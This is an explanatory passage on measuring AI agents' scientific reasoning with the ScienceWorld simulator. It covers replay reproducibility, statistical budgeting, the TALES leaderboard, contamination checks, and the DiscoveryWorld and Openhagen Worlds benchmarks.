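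A saved state can also look complete when it isn't. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) restored 24 saved states of a simulator in which tools sometimes fail at random. It restored each state five times and continued with a fixed program instead of a language model. Every check of the saved contents passed, yet the five continuations disagreed for 17 of the states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 22 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving that position made the replays exact. It also lets an evaluator give two agents the same sequence of random numbers, which makes a paired comparison more precise.

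*ChemWorld* (2026), a chemistry simulator for agents, resubmits every command, including the rejected ones, and requires the observations, rewards and end-of-episode signals to match the originals exactly. An evaluator could apply the same check to ScienceWorld by running each of its expert solutions twice and restarting the program in between.

An agent can behave differently from run to run even in a perfectly repeatable simulator. *SenWorld* (2026) points out that a simulator's seed doesn't control an external language model's version, sampling or retries. To repeat an episode exactly, researchers need a log of the model's replies.

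### Dividing a fixed budget

Training usually takes far more commands than testing. A WM-PPO run on ScienceWorld used about 128,000 commands after the shared starting point. Testing the finished agent once on all 284 variations in Gao and colleagues' test takes at most 11,360 commands, about 9% as many.

For an agent trained R times, with each run attempting the same V variations K times, the standard error of the average is roughly

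√(a²/R + b²/V + c²/(R × V × K)).

Here a is the standard deviation between training runs, b is the standard deviation between variations, and c is the standard deviation between attempts at the same variation. Suppose a is 5 points, b is 30 and c is 40. These values of b and c match the agent with 80% and 20% chances. Suppose a training run takes as much compute as 3,000 test episodes, and each method has enough compute for 10,000 episodes.

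| Training runs | Variations | Attempts per run at each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 | 5.1 points |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 3.7 points |
| 3 | 333 | 1 | 3.6 points |
| 3 | 37 | 9 | 5.9 points |

Two and three runs are almost equally good in this table, but it covers only one method. In a paired comparison, much of the variation term b²/V cancels, which favours more runs. If it cancelled completely, the standard error of the difference between two methods would be 5.1 points with two runs each and 4.5 with three. A third run also gives a better estimate of how much the runs differ.

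In practice, an evaluator can settle the numbers in this order:

1. Decide how small a difference would still matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error of the gap has to be about 2.8 times smaller than the difference. For 10 points of success rate near 50%, that takes about 390 variations per agent without pairing, or perhaps 190 with it. For 5 points it takes four times as many.
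2. Run a pilot on a few dozen development variations, with two attempts at each. If the two attempts nearly always agree, repeats are a waste of money.
3. Set aside money for at least three training runs of every method, including the baselines, and for five if the runs differ by more than the gap of interest. With five runs each, complete separation in favour of the new method would happen by luck only once in 252 comparisons.
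4. Spend the rest on new variations, with one attempt at each, and use the same variations for every agent. Add repeats only for task types that have run out of variations.
5. Before training starts, write down which checkpoint will count and what will happen to crashed or repeated runs.

If the budget covers only one training run per method, the study can still show that one trained agent beats another, but it provides little evidence about the methods themselves. Agents that rely on prompting alone have no training runs to repeat, so nearly all of the budget for them can go to new variations. Their results apply only to the version of the language model tested, so a later version needs a new test.

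## What a high score shows

The best language models have little left to gain on ScienceWorld. The best agent of 2022 averaged 17 out of 100. By December 2026, the ten leading models on TALES, the suite of text games from Cui and colleagues, averaged between 90.2 and 96.3 on its ScienceWorld tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 95.2.

Older scores are still cited. In April 2026, Ai2 wrote that top models scored in the low 80s as of early 2025. That figure matches the 82.3 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned in the first version of TALES. The TALES project page, Microsoft's *tale suite*, already lists 93% for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

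### How TALES arrives at its scores

Every model gets the same short prompt and up to 100 commands. Cui and colleagues run each task five times with different random seeds, using greedy decoding where a model allows it.

The evaluation that gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 96.3 records the highest score and allows restarts, so an agent that fails terminally seems to lose only the commands it has already used. Liu and colleagues, who report 75.9 for EMPO², would score the same failure at -100. The two results therefore don't belong in one ranking.

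The 96.3 is an average score, so it isn't a success rate either. Thirty tasks played five times each make 150 episodes, and at least six must have ended below 100 to produce that average. Most may have ended below 100, each missing a few points.

TALES uses only one variation of each task type, the first in the official test set. With so few variations, the standard error of a score near 95 could be as large as 4 points. The five repeats reduce only the part of that error that comes from differences between runs. The gap between first and tenth place is 6.1 points, less than the value of two of the 30 tasks. Testing on a different 30 variations could easily change the order.

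Taking the first variation each time also makes the tasks less varied than they look. In the published transcripts, separate agents have to melt, freeze and boil lead. These three tasks make up a tenth of the score and give little evidence of how a model would handle other substances.

The notes to the results table also affect how to interpret the scores. Five Anthropic models in the top ten submitted their commands through a tool instead of as plain text. Claude Fable 5 played each task only once. The full table leaves out two runs of a genetics task in which the model never returned a command.

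GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which Cui and colleagues describe as the best models at the time of writing, have no ScienceWorld score. The researchers skipped the easier games for these two and ran them only on Jericho, a set of 54 text adventures written for human players.

| Model | ScienceWorld | Jericho, first 100 commands |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.9 | 1.8 |
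| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.4 | 5.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.3 | 9.6 |
| o3 (medium effort) | 93.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.3 | 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.0 | 22.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (one run) | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 24.9 |
| Following a walkthrough | 100.0 | 58.2 |

### What ScienceWorld can still measure

ScienceWorld stopped separating the strongest models around the time of o3. Claude Fable 5 scores almost the same as o3 on ScienceWorld but 7 points higher on Jericho. If a company reports a two-point gain on ScienceWorld for its new model, the gain may come from a single task.

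Small models still have plenty of room to improve. A training method that adds 15 points to Qwen3.5-4B would stand out, but Claude Opus 4.7 already scores too high to gain that much. The top scores also show that an agent can earn nearly all the points from the text alone, so broken tasks are unlikely to explain a small model's low score. Very small models are less suitable for studying training methods. Qwen3.5-2B averages 3.3, so it would rarely complete a task and would learn little from a reward for completion.

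A training study on ScienceWorld is now better evidence about the method than about what AI can do. A trained 7-billion-parameter agent that solves most of the tasks may be useful because it is cheap to run, but larger models can do as well or better without any training on the simulator.

### Where the last points go

The average doesn't show which experiments the best models fail. Cui and colleagues list every model's score on each task in an appendix, but their analysis of strong models focuses mostly on Jericho. The ScienceWorld failures they describe in detail come from older Claude models.

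In one of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to boil lead. It walked from the workshop to the kitchen, then tried to pick up a red wire it had last seen in the workshop. In another, the same model had to freeze lead and opened the kitchen freezer. Cui and colleagues count this as a reasoning failure because a freezer is an unlikely place to find lead. That seems harsh, since an agent that has to freeze something has good reason to look at a freezer.

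Neither example involves a mistake about how lead melts or boils. Cui and colleagues also wrote programs to count two kinds of everyday error: failing to learn from feedback, for example by repeating a rejected command, and losing track of what is in reach. The top ten models made 4.4 to 9.5 such errors per game across TALES, against a median of 32 for all 76 model configurations. Models with fewer errors nearly always ranked higher. This suggests much of the rise in scores came from better handling of the game, though stronger models are probably better at the science as well.

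A drop in score can have the same kind of cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56.7 on ScienceWorld, 30 points below its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The drop more likely came from how the newer model played than from weaker knowledge of circuits and melting points, since some later Claude models lost most of their score on other games because of a formatting habit.

Cui and colleagues have released 47,022 logs of agents playing, so a researcher could read the best models' unfinished ScienceWorld episodes and sort them by what kept the agent from finishing.

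### Remembering the answer or doing the experiment

In 2022, Wang and colleagues observed that models could easily recall whether a familiar material conducts electricity but struggled to explain how they would test it. The tasks with unknown substances can help show whether today's high scores depend on this kind of recall.

Four of the 30 TALES tasks use an unnamed material or plant, and the overall average limits how badly a model can have done on them. Claude Opus 4.7 lost an average of 3.7 points per task, or 111 points over all 30. Even if it lost all 111 on these four tasks, it would still average (400 − 111) / 4 = 72 on them. The same calculation gives at least 64 for GPT-5.4, so neither model can be getting its high score from remembered facts alone.

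A high score still doesn't prove that the agents did the experiments, because each of the four tasks has two possible answers and an agent that guesses wrong may be able to restart and choose the other. A researcher could find out by checking the logs of each success on an unknown substance to see whether the agent took a relevant measurement before answering and whether it had already answered once.

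Liu and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison, although with a much smaller model. Agents trained with EMPO² and GRPO both scored about 18 points higher on the conductivity of named substances than on that of unknown ones, as expected if they relied on recall. But with 20 test episodes per task type, the standard error of EMPO²'s gap could be as large as 19 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

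### Whether models have seen the test

A model may also have memorized parts of ScienceWorld itself, since the simulator's code and expert solutions are public. Cui and colleagues suspect that many leading models learned about the games in TALES during training. Their clearest evidence comes from Zork, one of the Jericho games. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary for its first move included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a grue, a monster from Zork, before the game had.

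This evidence doesn't carry over directly to ScienceWorld. A Zork walkthrough works every time, but a ScienceWorld solution may fail in another variation because the objects have moved. TALES always uses the same 30 variations, which removes some of this protection against memorized solutions. The public logs also contain successful attempts at exactly these tasks, so future models trained on web data could learn the solutions.

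To test for this, an evaluator could run a model on the 30 TALES variations and on a few hundred others drawn at random from the official test set, with equal numbers from each task type. A much lower score on the second group would suggest memorisation, though the TALES variations could also be easier. A model released before the logs could serve as a control. If its scores show no such gap, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the first model's results.

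A model could have picked up general knowledge of the simulator from its documentation. This is harder to rule out because such knowledge would help on every variation, including new ones. The experiments are still real, but this possibility makes a high score weak evidence of how the model would cope with an unfamiliar laboratory program.

### The same models on longer games

The top ten models score between 14.5 and 22.8 on Jericho, compared with more than 90 on ScienceWorld. Some of that gap comes from the length of the games, since even an agent following a walkthrough would have earned only 58.2 after 100 commands. With 500 commands, GPT-6 Astra reaches 66.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 57.0, while a walkthrough earns 95.8.

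Allowing more commands does not always lead to a maximum score. In 29 of the 54 games, GPT-6 Astra did not reach the maximum in any of its five runs, although a walkthrough reaches it within 500 commands in 21 of those 29. These failures are more striking because the model had prior knowledge of the games. According to Cui and colleagues, earlier models would begin a remembered sequence and get stuck in loops after the first death or surprise, whereas GPT-6 Astra returns to the plan. They attribute its lead more to this ability to recover than to better knowledge of the games.

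A low score on Jericho suggests that success in ScienceWorld depends partly on short tasks with clear instructions, though it is no evidence that a model experiments badly, because Jericho doesn't test science. ScienceWorld's description of the melting task, for example, tells the agent to focus on the substance first and then change its state. Jericho's players have to work out much of the plan for themselves, as a researcher with an open question would.

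### Separate scores for doing and understanding

DiscoveryWorld (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024), a simulator from some of the researchers behind ScienceWorld, comes closer to open-ended research. Its 120 tasks are set on a fictional planet and cover eight topics at three levels of difficulty, with five variations of each. In one task, colonists fall ill after eating local food, and the agent has to find out why and fix the problem. The task description doesn't suggest a method.

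Each attempt gets three scores. Completion records whether the agent solved the task. Procedure gives partial credit for relevant steps, such as using each instrument on a sample. Knowledge measures whether the agent can state what it discovered.

In a task about tuning a reactor, for example, the agent gets one knowledge point for stating that a crystal's frequency depends on its density and another for giving the correct formula. A person or a language model assigns these points by reading the agent's notes, so the knowledge score can contain grading errors.

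Jansen and colleagues tested three agents built on GPT-4o and recruited 11 scientists with a master's degree or doctorate. The scientists played only the two harder levels, so the table averages over those:

| Player | Procedure | Completion | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Plan-and-execute agent | 57% | 16% | 1% |
| Hypothesizer, which keeps notes on its hypotheses | 54% | 15% | 14% |
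| Human scientists | 79% | 66% | 55% |

ReAct looks fairly close to the scientists when judged only on procedure. It took many of the right steps but rarely solved the problem. ScienceWorld's partial credit resembles this procedure score, which is a reason to ask for success rates even when the average score is high.

Completion and knowledge scores can also differ. On the middle level of a task about which nutrients plants need, ReAct succeeded in 60% of attempts but never stated the rule. On the easiest protein task, Hypothesizer had a perfect knowledge score but completed the task in only 40% of attempts. Some of the human scientists got stuck in the reactor task and tried every possible frequency, which can succeed without revealing the formula.

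DiscoveryWorld also includes ten simple tests of everyday skills, such as moving through doors or measuring an object. ReAct completed 60% of these, but found a particular room in only 20% of attempts. Part of its low score on the research tasks may come from trouble using the simulator, even though Jansen and colleagues let the agents teleport.

Ai2's April 2026 article reports that some of the best systems had a success rate of about 20% on the harder tasks, compared with about 70% for scientists. In the same article, Peter Jansen, who led the work on both simulators, refers to the best systems of "a year ago", so the 20% figure is a poor guide to current models. GPT-4o, which powered the agents in the table, scores 61.4 on ScienceWorld in TALES, about 35 points below Claude Opus 4.7.

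ScienceWorld could also use the knowledge score with little extra work. After each episode, the evaluator could ask the agent what it concluded and which observation supports the conclusion, then check the reply against the log. An agent that put an unknown object in the right box without testing it would have no observation to cite.

### Tests that shut out guessing

In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) designs the tasks to address guessing and recall. The suite has 27 families of generated tasks, including finding a counterfeit coin, locating a fault in a circuit and working out a chemical reaction. Each task hides a fact, such as the position of the fault, and the agent has a limited number of experiments to uncover it. The agent then commits to an answer, which a program checks. The agent can read the complete scoring rule at every step.

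Lorup includes a difficulty level only if it passes a test with scripted players on 64 practice instances. One player, the oracle, is an ideal reasoner that tracks all hypotheses that still fit the evidence and chooses the experiment that best separates them. It must solve at least 75% of the instances. The best plausible strategy that skips the reasoning may solve no more than 25%, and specific shortcuts no more than 35%.

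ScienceWorld's two-box tasks would fail this test because guessing succeeds about half the time, twice what Lorup allows. If the agent had to sort four unknown objects in a single attempt and got credit only if all four were right, guessing would succeed 1 time in 16, or about 6%.

The suite has 92 core levels, meant partly for training small models, and 86 harder ones. Some of the harder levels are campaigns, in which the agent answers a series of questions about one hidden system and can't change its earlier answers. Lorup generates the final test instances with a key that is never distributed, so they can't be in a model's training data.

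DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast model, solved 32 of 84 hard instances when it could use up to 16,384 tokens per reply. At its highest reasoning effort, with up to 393,216 tokens, it solved 57. The oracle solved 79. Changing the reasoning settings therefore closed more than half of the gap between the model and the oracle.

In a pilot, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 85% of the hard instances. It did worst on the longest campaigns, those with eight or more stages, where it solved 8 of 14 and the oracle solved 13. It ran in different software from the DeepSeek model, so comparisons with that model are approximate. Lorup also adjusted the harder levels after seeing how one model did on the final instances, which may have made them especially hard for that model.

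These tasks are simplified, and Lorup treats the 15 families with harder levels as tests of experimental reasoning, not of knowledge in a scientific field. The tasks help separate choosing experiments from interpreting their results, two skills that ScienceWorld's score combines. In one family, running every allowed experiment in a fixed order and leaving the analysis to the oracle solves at least 98% of the core practice instances, so the hard part is interpreting the results. In another, the same approach solves at most 28%, so the agent has to choose its experiments well.

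Lorup also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the model's own successful attempts. The model's success rate on the core levels of the families used in training rose from 9.0% to 14.8%, partly because it got better at formatting its commands.
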